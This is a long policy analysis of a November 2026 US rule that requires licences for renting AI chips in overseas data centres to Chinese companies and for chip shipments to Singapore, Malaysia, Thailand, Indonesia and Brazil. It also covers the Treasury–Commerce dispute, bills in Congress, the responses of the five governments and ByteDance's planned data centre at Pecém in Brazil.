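*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a report for the South Korean newspaper Electronic Times, explains that the November rule closes both routes based on counting transistors to designers that are located in the five countries or in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. A factory can overcome the presumption for these designers' chips only if the designer is approved or authorised. According to 이, the designers that had relied on the two routes were mostly small and medium-sized and did not have approved status.

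Suppose a Malaysian start-up designs a network chip with 10 billion transistors and has TSMC make and package it. Until November, TSMC could count the transistors, attest that there were fewer than 30 billion and send the chips to Malaysia without a licence. Now TSMC has to treat them as advanced AI chips, even though they are not, and needs a licence to send them there unless BIS has approved the start-up.

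The start-up can in principle win approval if it shows that it has designed chips or has credible plans to do so, discloses its ownership and satisfies a committee of several US agencies. But the committee also considers the home country's export controls and support for international control agreements, so a Malaysian company may have trouble for the same reason that Malaysia is on the list. The start-up cannot use the authorised route either, because none of the five countries is in the groups from which BIS accepts authorised designers.

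A Chinese-owned designer in Singapore is in a worse position. BIS does not accept companies with a Chinese parent as approved or authorised designers, so the factory can only apply for a licence. According to 이, the change is meant to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia and ordering AI chips from Taiwanese or South Korean factories in pieces that stay below the transistor limit. The January 2025 rule left this gap because an accurate transistor count for each package doesn't show what a customer will do with thousands of packages. The change also restricts every honest designer in the five countries who lacks approval.

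The approved packagers include HT Micron in Brazil and KESM in Malaysia. Because the new restriction depends on the designer, KESM's statement of the transistor count is still sufficient for a chip from a German designer, but no longer for one from a Malaysian designer.

### What survives of the AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule but keeps a licence exception that is particularly relevant to factories in the five countries, called Advanced Compute Manufacturing. In its January 2025 form, the exception lets private companies receive advanced AI chips without a licence to develop, produce or store such products. The companies must be outside Macau and the D:5 countries and have no parent there, and the most powerful chips must come from an approved or authorised designer. A factory in Penang that builds Nvidia chips into servers could therefore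 still receive them without a licence, but a nearby data centre that wanted to use the same chips would need one.

BIS also kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule, the legal basis for its jurisdiction over AI chips made abroad.

### Comments on the rule

Companies, governments and members of the public can send BIS comments until 19 January 2027. The 60-day comment period would have ended on 18 January, but that is a US public holiday. BIS publishes the comments, but an operator submitting customer contracts as evidence can mark the confidential parts if it also supplies a version for publication.

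US export control law does not require BIS to consult the public before issuing such rules, and comments do not always lead to looser rules. BIS also invited comments on the chip controls of October 2022 and tightened them a year later.

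## Washington's case for the rule

Supporters of the rule start from the fact that a Chinese company can do much the same with a rented chip as with one it owns. Their argument has four steps:

1. Computing power goes a long way towards deciding which country leads in AI.
2. Advanced AI has military and intelligence uses, so China's progress in it affects US security.
3. Refusing to sell chips to Chinese companies achieves little if they can rent the same chips abroad.
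4. The United States therefore has to control renting as it controls buying.

### The security argument

Washington can withhold chips more easily than anything else a developer needs, so the claim about computing power can hold even if chips are not the most important input. Chips are physical goods, only a few companies can make the best ones, and those companies depend on American technology. Developers also need engineers, data and good algorithms, but China has plenty of engineers and data, and algorithms spread through published papers and people who change jobs. If Jared Kaplan of Anthropic is right that better algorithms account for most of the recent progress, a shortage of chips will slow Chinese developers without stopping them.

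Supporters would count a delay as a success because they see AI as a race. On the day the rule came out, John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), said that it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security says the lead matters for security because advanced models could help a hostile state develop better weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks and espionage, steal algorithms and spread disinformation. This list is not evidence that anyone has rented chips for such purposes. But a trained model is a file, so a company that trained one for commercial customers can give a copy to an army at almost no cost. If Washington waited until a military customer appeared, the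 model would already be trained. This is probably the best reason for applying the control to Chinese companies whether or not they have military links.

There is some evidence that China's military wants the hardware. *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*, published by Talking Points Memo on 24 November, cites a New York Times report that the military had been "openly seeking" Nvidia's chips since 2019. According to the same report, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, dismissed worries about military use as overblown. The article also mentions Nvidia's Jetson Orin computers, which Ukrainian investigators found in Russian drones and a cruise missile. These show that AI is useful in war, but a Jetson is a small computer inside the weapon. Nobody rents it in a data centre, and the November rule would not have kept it out of Russia.

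Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill in 2025 on renting American technology. He told Congress at the time that reaching the technology "through the cloud" gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the export restrictions, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report in Newsday.

One could reply that renting is safer for the United States than selling, because an operator can cut off a customer but a seller cannot take back a chip. But cutting off a customer does not undo a training run once the customer has downloaded the model's weights. The reply is stronger for companies that use rented chips to answer their users' questions, since they need the chips every day.

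The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the new control brings remote access further into line with the controls on physical shipments. It also says that the United States wants other countries to adopt American technology for legitimate commercial purposes. This aim helps explain why the administration preferred the new rule to the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for chips worldwide. Under the new rule, a Japanese or German operator without large Chinese customers can still buy chips much as before.

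The case for the separate licence for the five countries depends on the risk that someone will move the chips to another country after delivery. The argument about renting does not justify this licence, because a Brazilian university that buys one server, for example, is not renting anything to China.

### A Commerce rule written by the Treasury

The Commerce Department issues the export controls on AI chips, and BIS normally drafts them itself, in consultation with other departments. BIS said this rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defence policy. The credit is unusual because the Treasury is in charge of financial sanctions and has no general responsibility for export controls. BIS did not explain the credit in its press release.

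Work on the rule began well before the cabinet quarrel that surrounded its publication. A small group in the administration was drafting it by the end of August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access*. In early November attention turned to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China, and Huang resigned after scrutiny of his ties to the company's former head. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal. The scandal may have hastened the rule but cannot have prompted it, because drafting had already begun.

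Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted Commerce to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, which would have restricted the company's purchases of American goods. He confronted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about this in the White House Situation Room on 5 November, as Curi and Caputo first reported in *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (2026). Lutnick did not immediately commit to anything, according to ChinaTechNews's *US Treasury Secy Confronts Commerce Secy* (2026), which retells a CNN report.

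Bessent made the dispute public on 13 November. He told CNBC that the Treasury, the State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had supported listing Megaspeed for months, but that "Commerce has the pen", as Inquisitr's *Scott Bessent blames Commerce for not blacklisting Megaspeed* (2026) recounts. He added that any leakage of chips gave China an advantage and hurt American companies. Three days later BIS issued the remote access rule and said the Treasury had helped write it.

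President Trump acknowledged the tension between the two departments on the same day. Newsday reported that he suggested Lutnick may have held back the restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. Trump said he understood both sides and that relations with China were very good. He was leaving for Asia that day and expected to meet Xi Jinping for the third time in 2026.

These events suggest two readings of the press release. Commerce may have wanted to distance itself from a rule that could anger Beijing, or the Treasury may have wanted credit for acting while Commerce hesitated. Both could be true, and no official has publicly clarified which is correct. The Senate will question Lutnick on 17 December. According to Paktechstan, a technology news site, it has voted to subpoena him if he does not attend.

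The rule's authorship will affect how it works, because BIS still has to run it. BIS officials will decide what counts as a "significant" amount of computing power, review the applications and read the public comments. If they are less keen on the rule than the Treasury was, they can soften it through licensing decisions without changing the text.

### The case that the rule is too lenient

Many who accept the security argument want stricter controls. Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, was still calling for tougher controls a week after BIS issued the rule. According to Talking Points Memo, he wrote that he had warned the administration from the start about smuggling and remote access, and that Megaspeed was "just the tip of the iceberg". The rule leaves several gaps that the government's own argument would seem to justify closing.

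Under the new control, BIS reviews licence applications case by case and does not presume that it will refuse them, even if the data centre uses Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. When a Chinese company wants to buy chips more powerful than the H200, BIS's policy has been to presume that it will refuse. A Chinese company could therefore face an easier test when it rents the newest chips than when it buys them, although the control is based on the idea that renting and buying give it the same computing power.

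Case-by-case review also lets current politics heavily influence licensing. A president who wants a calm summit with Xi could have BIS approve large rentals, and one who wants leverage could have it refuse them. In the rule's defence, individual review allows BIS to approve a harmless customer, such as a Chinese carmaker that runs its European customer service on rented chips, which would fit the aim of spreading American technology for commercial use. Published criteria would serve the same purpose and give officials less freedom, but BIS has offered none for the remote access licence, only a promise of individual review.

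Another objection to the exemption for recommender systems is that it could indirectly help with the training that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wants to prevent. Even if ByteDance uses its exempt chips only to choose videos, it no longer needs other chips for that work and can use those to train language models. How much this helps depends on where the company's users are. Chips that serve viewers in Jakarta need to be fairly close to them, so a cluster in northern China would be a poor substitute, and an exempt cluster in Southeast Asia may free up little capacity in China. BIS defends the exemption on the grounds that recommender systems pose less of a threat, but this does not address what ByteDance could do with the other chips.

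The most awkward problem for the government is that it also lets companies sell chips directly to China. It has licensed the sale of more than 879,000 AI chips to China, over 1,000 times the roughly 760 rented H100s it regards as a possible danger, although companies delivered far fewer than the licenses allow.

The two policies are easier to reconcile if the aim is to let Washington decide which Chinese companies get chips, and on what terms. A licence for H200s comes with security conditions and a 25% tariff, whereas renting chips required no permission before November. But this makes the case for the rule a weaker argument about supervision. It no longer supports Moolenaar's claim that America's most advanced AI chips are "simply not for sale" to China, except in the narrow sense that the H200 is no longer Nvidia's best chip.

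Cabinet members do not describe the policy consistently either. In the interview that Inquisitr quotes, Bessent said Trump had made it very clear that China should not receive any Nvidia chips "above H100s". Yet eleven months earlier, Trump had agreed to sales of the H200, the H100's successor. Huang has defended sales by arguing that a ban would hand the Chinese market to Chinese chipmakers, but a government that fully accepted this argument would have little reason to restrict rentals.

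The control also does not apply to data centres inside the United States, which Chinese companies may still use from abroad. A defender can argue that American authorities can inspect such a data centre, question its owners under oath and shut off a customer by court order, none of which they can do in Johor. These powers make abuse easier to stop once someone discovers it, but they do not prevent a lawful training run, which produces the same weights in Texas as in Malaysia.

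### What Congress wants to add

Lawler's bill, the Remote Access Security Act, passed the House in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but it had not become law when BIS issued its rule. It would add remote access to the activities that BIS may regulate, alongside exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. BIS could then require a licence for the rental itself, even if no chips were shipped or transferred.

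That would strengthen the November rule where it is legally weakest. BIS could control a data centre that received its chips years ago and has never changed its customers, and operators could no longer rely on the 2009 letter, which said that this kind of service was outside the regulations. BIS could also apply the power to data centres in the United States. But the bill would not require such controls, so an administration could choose not to impose them.

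Three other measures have come closer to passing because their sponsors want to attach them to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that authorises military spending. Congress has passed this law every year for more than half a century, so proposals that might stall on their own have a better chance as part of it. Chow (2026) reported on the plan in July in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. A week later, Williams (2026) reported in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* that the House had passed its version of the defence bill by 216 votes to 212, largely along party lines. The narrow margin is weak evidence of how much support chip controls have, because members were voting on the whole military budget.

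*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, gives the fullest account of the three measures. The AI Overwatch Act, championed by the Republican senator Jim Banks, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. During that time, a president could not allow Blackwell sales to China as Trump did with the H200. The bill would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It includes language, backed by Senator Dave McCormick, against Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centres.

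The Chip Security Act would make Commerce require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. Tracking could help catch smugglers, but it would not show who is renting a chip. If a company in Beijing rents an H100 in Johor, the chip's location still matches its export papers.

Some supporters of the idea find the Chip Security Act too weak as well. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer without legal training, examines the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. That version gives Commerce up to a year to require a security mechanism and lets it choose "periodic" audits instead of electronic tracking. Rehman objects that a company can move incriminating equipment if it knows when the auditors are coming, and notes that nuclear inspectors avoid this by giving little or no notice. The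 objection is sound, although the word "periodic" does not prevent Commerce from ordering surprise visits.

The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines from companies such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan, and give their governments 150 days to bring their own controls into line. Negotiators replaced a complete ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement that companies get American permission first. The act matters to the November rule because controls on American chips lose much of their force if China can make equally good ones.

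On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls, agreed to attach the three measures to the defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, notes that he had not publicly supported them before. According to Faisal, Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed, and congressional leaders expected to release the text within days. Both houses still had to pass the final bill and send it to the president.

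The sponsors have reason to be cautious until then. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, lobbied to remove Banks's earlier measure, the Gain AI Act, from that year's defence bill. Banks reminded Huang of this at a Senate hearing on 3 December and asked how he could now be in favour. Huang also acknowledged there that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Talking Points Memo reported that support this time might be broad enough to override a presidential veto, which takes two-thirds of the votes in each house.

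If the measures drop out of the defence bill, they will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors will have to start again under Democratic majorities in both houses. Leading Democrats have mostly attacked the administration for doing too little. In July Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, formally demanded records of what she called the administration's failure to enforce the controls on AI chips, according to the committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026). Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that in September she joined Senators Chuck Schumer and Andy Kim at a news conference to press Trump over his meeting with Xi. The day before the rule came out, EconoTimes' *US lawmaker seeks tighter chip export controls over Nvidia concerns* (2026) reported that Representative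 Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, wanted Congress to tighten the controls before the end of the year.

Warren supports all three measures in the defence bill. At the hearing with Huang, she accused him of misleading the public about chip sales to China, according to her office's statement (*Warren Opening Statement at Jensen Huang Hearing*, YubaNet, 2026). Kevin Cramer, a Republican on the committee, already calls her its chair. He told Politico that even if Trump talked other Republicans out of new legislation, Warren and several Republicans on the committee would "put the screws to these people".

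## How Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia see the rule

Southeast Asian governments have long courted both American and Chinese technology companies. Wen (2026), in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*, calls a "professed geopolitical neutrality" part of the region's appeal, because it meant American computing power there could potentially serve Chinese demand. The November rule requires a US licence for large deals of that kind, and also for chips going to local companies with no Chinese customers.

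The region has a serious case against the rule. Malaysia, for example, trades with both the United States and China and applies Malaysian law. Renting chips to a company in Beijing broke no Malaysian law, and BIS itself had written twice that a remote computing service was not an export. Computing power is also a general-purpose technology, and one data centre may serve a hospital, a bank and an online shop. If a tenant breaks the law, the authorities can act against that tenant. Requiring a licence for every server burdens the hospital because of another tenant it has never dealt with. The exemption for American-owned buyers makes this harder to accept, because it depends on who owns the buyer, not on how carefully the buyer checks its customers.

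The weak point in this case is the promise that each country will enforce its own laws. The laws that Singapore and Malaysia have relied on so far mainly cover false paperwork and chips leaving the country, and do much less to cover who uses the chips that stay.

### Singapore and "trusted access"

Singapore's digital and trade ministries said in a joint statement on the morning of 17 November that they were studying the measure (AsiaOne, *US chip export control*, 2026). They were also discussing with US officials how Singapore companies could keep "trusted access" (AsiaOne, *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres*, 2026). Josephine Teo, the digital minister, used the same phrase that day at a conference in San Francisco. She wanted legitimate businesses to keep getting critical AI infrastructure (Ng, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’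 for legitimate businesses*, 2026).

Teo also met Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, on 17 November. They agreed to work on "practical arrangements" for Singapore users of advanced American technology. These would probably help Singtel, a Singaporean telecoms group that doesn't qualify for the exemption for American-owned buyers. Young (2026) reports in *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge* that Singtel plans to work with the government to get the licences it needs, and that operators in Singapore expected limited disruption.

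Prime Minister Lawrence Wong set out Singapore's position in Manila on the same day, after a summit of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). He said Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but will act against businesses that use the country to get round them. He also offered to facilitate American checks on how companies in Singapore use their chips (Tham, 2026, *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). A week later, according to AsiaOne, Wong said the government would ensure that businesses complied with other countries' export controls.

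Singapore declines to enforce American rules but promises that companies will follow them. It can act on that promise when a company lies, because a false declaration can be an offence in Singapore whatever American law requires. In February 2025 police and customs opened an investigation into whether several companies, including Megaspeed, had made false declarations when they bought servers. BIS officials inspected Megaspeed's goods and documents on site in June 2025. But an operator that openly rents 5,000 H100s to a company in Beijing has deceived nobody, so a law against false declarations does not apply.

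Wong also played down the economic effect, saying that most of the advanced chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country. Tham reported that Nvidia attributed 22% of its revenue to Singapore, but that only 1% of the chips are used there, according to figures for 2025. Companies place orders through Singapore and have the goods sent elsewhere. If an office in Singapore pays for chips that go straight from Taiwan to Texas, the new licence requirement for shipments to Singapore should not apply. Wong expected Singapore to lose some transshipment business but thought it could manage the loss. He was more concerned about the chips that local companies and data centres use. Ten days later Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong still could not confirm whether Nvidia had stopped sending servers to Singapore.

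On 1 December Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told reporters that Washington wanted Singapore "to shape the standard for trusted AI data centres". He praised Singapore's cooperation and said trustworthy companies would keep their access to American technology, according to *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres* (Garekar, 2026). This message was friendlier than Commerce's finding two weeks earlier of a "higher-than-normal" risk of diversion. But Helberg speaks for the State Department, and he noted that Commerce handles export controls. His remarks show goodwill but do not commit BIS to approving any licence.

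Singapore already has part of the legal framework for such a standard. In October 2026 its parliament passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill, under which about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres will need a licence. Lee (2026), in *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*, reports that the regulator can fine companies up to S$1 million or 10% of their turnover in Singapore. The law covers security, resilience and energy efficiency, not chip exports, but the government could add a duty to identify customers to the licensing rules.

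Cooperation has been less smooth than Helberg suggested. Singapore's home affairs ministry has complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help its investigations despite repeated requests, especially in a case involving the American server maker Super Micro. Singapore can hardly prosecute a false statement to an American supplier without evidence from the American side.

### Malaysia's permits and its trade agreement

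Malaysia was the first of the four to write a rule specifically about American AI chips. Since 14 July 2025, anyone who exports high-performance AI chips of US origin from Malaysia, or moves them through the country, has needed a permit and has had to give the authorities 30 days' notice. The government acted after pressure from Washington (AsiaOne, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). The permit should help catch traders who bring servers into Malaysia and send them on to China, but it does not apply to operators who keep the servers in Johor and rent them out.

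Three months later, in October 2025, Malaysia and the United States signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade. Malaysia agreed to cooperate on export controls for sensitive technology and to stop its companies from undermining US controls. The agreement was to take effect only after both governments completed their legal procedures. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs that the agreement had reduced, which removed much of Malaysia's benefit from it. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim referred to "the existing agreements" and ongoing negotiations in parliament on 1 December, but it remains unclear whether the export-control terms are in force. Data centre operators need a BIS licence for their chips either way. The agreement's status matters more for the Malaysian government's own obligations, for example if a Malaysian company helps a Chinese customer avoid the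 controls.

In the week before the rule, Malaysia was preparing to tighten its supervision. *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reported on 13 November that the country was cooperating with Singapore and the US. The day before, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani had said Malaysia was considering a law to monitor data centres. Applicants would have to disclose who operates the facility, where it is and how many AI chips they are bringing in. These details would help officials notice missing chips, but officials would also need a list of customers to find out who rents the chips.

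Johari said at the time that he had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit. He could not see "what law that we need to use" if the company had bought chips for its own data centres, and the law did have this gap. But by 18 November Malaysia was investigating the unit (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). A day later a deputy minister told parliament that the government would work with customs and enforcement agencies to review chip shipments for illegal re-exports (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports*, 2026).

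Johari first responded to the rule itself by telling operators to comply. He said it would give investors "clear direction", and he wanted Washington to clarify the licensing terms and how the rule treats services to third parties. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that the government would then inform all 117 approved data centre projects. The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) carries the dateline Shenzhen, so the minister was visiting China when he asked Malaysian companies to follow an American rule against Chinese customers.

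Johari was firmer about accusations of smuggling. He said Malaysia had received no evidence that data centre tenants had re-exported chips in breach of US rules, and he asked for names and shipping documents. "We cannot simply accuse," he added. His request is reasonable because BIS published no evidence about individual countries when it issued the rule.

On 24 November the United States added Megaspeed and six related entities in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its trade blacklist. Malaysia's trade ministry had its investment agency tell data centres not to host the seven entities, lease them space or provide them with services, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). This advice goes further than the American listing, which restricts the supply of goods and technology but does not in itself forbid leasing space, and it is a considerable concession for a country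 that stresses its own laws.

Anwar told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would accept conditions on chips that American companies make there, including a requirement to export them only to the United States. Malaysia would not accept conditions that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in the country and making chips for their own markets. *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he had put this position to President Trump in Manila. Anwar compared the American requirement to that of a Saudi investor who produces oil in Malaysia and wants it sent to Saudi Arabia for processing.

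Anwar was objecting to something different from the November rule, which mainly covers chips shipped to Malaysia and who uses them there. The rule does not require American companies to send Malaysian-made chips to the United States or forbid Chinese companies to invest in Malaysia, although it makes it much harder for Chinese companies to get American chips for a data centre there. Anwar may have been describing a separate demand in the trade talks. He did not say in his speech how Malaysia would respond if Washington asked it to limit Chinese companies' use of rented chips.

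### Thailand

Thai officials have mostly been reassuring. Narit Therdsteerasukdi, who heads Thailand's investment board, said on 18 November that the rule was unlikely to hurt investment. He argued that Thailand is at no disadvantage because Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia face the same conditions. He also noted that Thailand's main digital investors are American companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. He thought the extra reporting could make the industry more credible, according to Bangkokbiznews' *‘BOI’ มั่นใจสหรัฐคุมส่งออกชิปไม่กระทบไทย ชี้อนุมัติโครงการคุณภาพ* (2026). Thailand Business News' *Bank of Thailand Sees Limited Impact from US AI Chip Curbs* (2026) reported that the central bank also expected a limited impact, but attached a condition to its forecast.

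Narit's first argument works only for the three neighbours he named, because an investor can also choose Vietnam, India or Japan, which are not on the list. His second argument is sound for the American companies but is of little help to Thai ones. An industry source quoted in The Nation's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) expects American cloud companies to gain an advantage, because Thai operators will face slower purchases and closer scrutiny. They will have to find out who owns each customer, who uses the computing power and whether the customer is passing it on. The source also thinks that Chinese cloud companies in Thailand might switch to Chinese chips.

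Commerce Minister Suphajee Suthumpun was more cautious. She asked several agencies to assess the effects and said that only 0.7% of Thailand's chip imports came from the United States. The same Bangkokbiznews report gives 6–7% for the product codes in the American notice. Neither number measures Thailand's exposure well, because a server shipped from Taiwan to Bangkok needs an American licence even though Thai customs would not record it as an import from the United States. Suphajee warned that import figures could not settle the question, since the rule also affects renting and services to customers in other countries. Her ministry's spokesman stressed that the rule requires case-by-case licences and is not a ban.

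Thailand had already agreed in principle to cooperate with the United States on export controls, in a joint statement on trade in October 2025. It also has a 2019 law on trade in goods that could contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The law lets officials stop a shipment to a weapons programme, which is very different from stopping a Chinese company from renting chips in Bangkok to train a commercial language model.

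### Indonesia

Indonesia made a similar commitment in July 2025, when it and the United States announced the framework of a trade agreement. The framework covered cooperation on export controls and investment security, and American buyers' access to Indonesia's industrial commodities, including critical minerals. In negotiations, Washington can cite Indonesia's promise to cooperate, but that promise is much less specific than Malaysia's permit rule.

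The regional argument about Chinese tenants is probably strongest in Indonesia. With more than 280 million people, it is a large market for Chinese apps, and TikTok owns most of the Indonesian online shop Tokopedia. A Chinese company with chips in Jakarta may therefore be using them to serve Indonesians. The exemption for recommender systems covers part of this business, but not a chatbot that answers shoppers' questions. A company running such a chatbot on more than about 760 H100s at a data centre would bring that data centre under the licence requirement.

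### What a negotiated arrangement could contain

The United States has already exchanged chips for safeguards in the Gulf. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. A year earlier, BIS had set up a programme to approve foreign data centres in advance. Applicants had to disclose details of their customers and security and accept American inspections, and their governments had to provide assurances. Approved data centres could then receive chips without a separate licence for every shipment.

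If BIS and Singapore made a similar arrangement for Singtel, BIS would approve the company once, for an agreed number of chips. Singtel would report where the chips were, who rented them, who each customer's ultimate parent was, and how much computing power each customer could use. Inspectors could check the serial numbers of the chips on site against the shipping records. Singtel would also have to report if a customer's ownership changed or its share grew. BIS could suspend further deliveries if it found a breach.

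Counting chips shows whether any have left the building, but as Helberg said, knowing a chip's location "answers only half the question". To find out who uses the chips, inspectors need contracts, payment records and logs of who connected to the machines. Customers may object to a foreign government seeing these, and a subtenant may not appear in them. Wong's offer to facilitate American checks is a good start, but agreeing on what inspectors may see will be harder.

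The Gulf model may also require more concessions than Southeast Asian governments want to make. G42 promised to phase out Chinese equipment as it sought closer ties with American companies. Anwar has ruled out conditions that would keep Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia. He might accept an arrangement limited to American chips, but one that required a data centre to give up all its Chinese suppliers and customers would be much harder to defend at home.

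Approving large operators would do little for small buyers. A Thai university that needs one server is unlikely to hire staff to report its users to BIS. Singapore and its neighbours could therefore also ask for an allowance for small orders, like the one in the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS could add the allowance to the final rule after the comment period ends in January.

### Who has most to lose, and who can bargain

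Malaysia has the most data centre construction at stake. Its 117 projects have a combined maximum power demand of about 23,500 megawatts, and roughly one megawatt of H100 servers is enough to reach the remote access limit. Most of that power may never go to AI chips or Chinese customers, but even 1% of it could run more than 200 clusters of that size. The United States is the largest source of Malaysia's approved investment, followed by China and Singapore. This gives Washington strong leverage over Malaysia, but American companies that build there also have a reason to lobby for workable terms. Anwar said he wanted to use their role in the negotiations.

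Singapore uses far fewer chips, and its government is willing to let inspectors in, which Washington wants. American AI companies have also been expanding there. Anthropic opened an office, and OpenAI started an applied AI laboratory in May. But Megaspeed is based in Singapore, so any promise about trusted data centres will raise questions about that case. Thailand can point to its American investors, who are largely exempt from the country licence and so have less reason to press for Thai-owned competitors. Indonesia's minerals and large domestic market give it some influence over trade terms, even if they have no direct connection with chips.

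A joint ASEAN position would give the four more bargaining power, and their leaders had a chance to agree on one because they were meeting in Manila when the rule came out. But Wong and Anwar each argued for their own country there, and the members' interests differ. Only four of the 11 members are on the list, so Vietnam or the Philippines could gain projects that leave Malaysia, at least until Washington adds them too. Narit's satisfaction that Thailand's rivals face the same rule also suggests that the four see one another as competitors. If Singapore gets trusted access first, it will have an advantage over the other three and less reason to hold out for a common deal.

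### How well the claim of neutrality holds up

Washington's answer to the claim of neutrality is that if a Malaysian operator rents American chips to anyone who pays, Chinese companies get computing power that the United States has tried to deny them. Neutrality also does not entitle a country to set the terms on which it gets another country's technology. A manufacturer can refuse to supply a shop that resells to a customer the manufacturer has turned down, even if the shop treats all its customers fairly.

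This is a good answer to the argument that a host country's neutrality is enough to justify large rentals to Chinese companies. The governments can reply that they relied on the rules as BIS had explained them, and that Washington is inconsistent too, since it has licensed sales of H200s to China and lets Chinese companies use data centres in Texas. Those are fair criticisms of American policy, but a company in Beijing can still use chips in Johor to train a model.

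The answer does little to justify the separate licence for the five countries, which is based on the risk that someone will move the chips elsewhere. Malaysia has asked to see the manifests in response to that concern.

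## Why Brazil is on the list, and how it has answered

Brazil is the least obvious of the five countries on the list. The other four are in Southeast Asia, which trades heavily with China, and three of them host the companies that Washington blacklisted in the Megaspeed case. Brazil hosts none of those companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cites the risk of diversion for all five countries and says nothing specific about Brazil.

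The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026), published the day after the rule came out, says BIS "never explains why" it grouped Brazil with four Southeast Asian hubs. According to the newsletter, the most likely reason is a data centre that a Brazilian company is building at the port of Pecém for TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

### The data centre at Pecém

Pecém is an industrial and port complex near Fortaleza, in the north-eastern state of Ceará. Omnia, a data centre developer owned by the Brazilian investment firm Pátria, began construction there in early 2026, and ByteDance has a contract to buy the capacity. Omnia's partner in the project, the wind power company Casa dos Ventos, is to supply the electricity. Folha de S.Paulo's *Data center da ByteDance no Brasil enfrenta restrição dos EUA* (2026), a Bloomberg report, puts the size at 300 megawatts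 and the cost at US$10 billion. The data centre would be ByteDance's largest outside China.

Ceará has plenty of wind and sun, and Fortaleza has South America's largest hub of undersea fibre-optic cables. Companies at Pecém also get tax incentives for exporting data, which means processing it in Brazil for users elsewhere. ByteDance has said the site will serve only TikTok, in markets outside the United States, Europe, China and Brazil, and that it is not designed for training AI models.

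A week before the rule, TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly weighs expanding its Brazil data center project* (2026) reported that ByteDance was looking for developers for a second phase at Pecém. According to the Bloomberg report, that phase would be larger than the first, and ByteDance had also held early talks about a project of similar size outside the port area. Alibaba's cloud business announced two Brazilian data centres in August but did not give their size.

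Even the first phase is very large compared with the remote access control's limit of 12,000,000 TPP, which about one megawatt of H100 servers would reach. A video service needs many ordinary servers for storage and streaming, but if even a tenth of Pecém's power went to H100 servers and their cooling, ByteDance would have more than 20 times the limit.

### Which licences the chips would need

Much depends on whether Omnia buys the chips and rents them to ByteDance, or ByteDance installs its own servers in Omnia's building, as large tenants often do. The table assumes that ByteDance uses more computing power than the limit allows.

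| What ByteDance does at Pecém | If Omnia buys the chips | If ByteDance buys the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Only chooses videos for TikTok users | Five-country licence | Five-country licence and the older licence for Chinese-owned companies |
| Also trains or runs other AI models | Five-country licence and remote access licence | All three licences |

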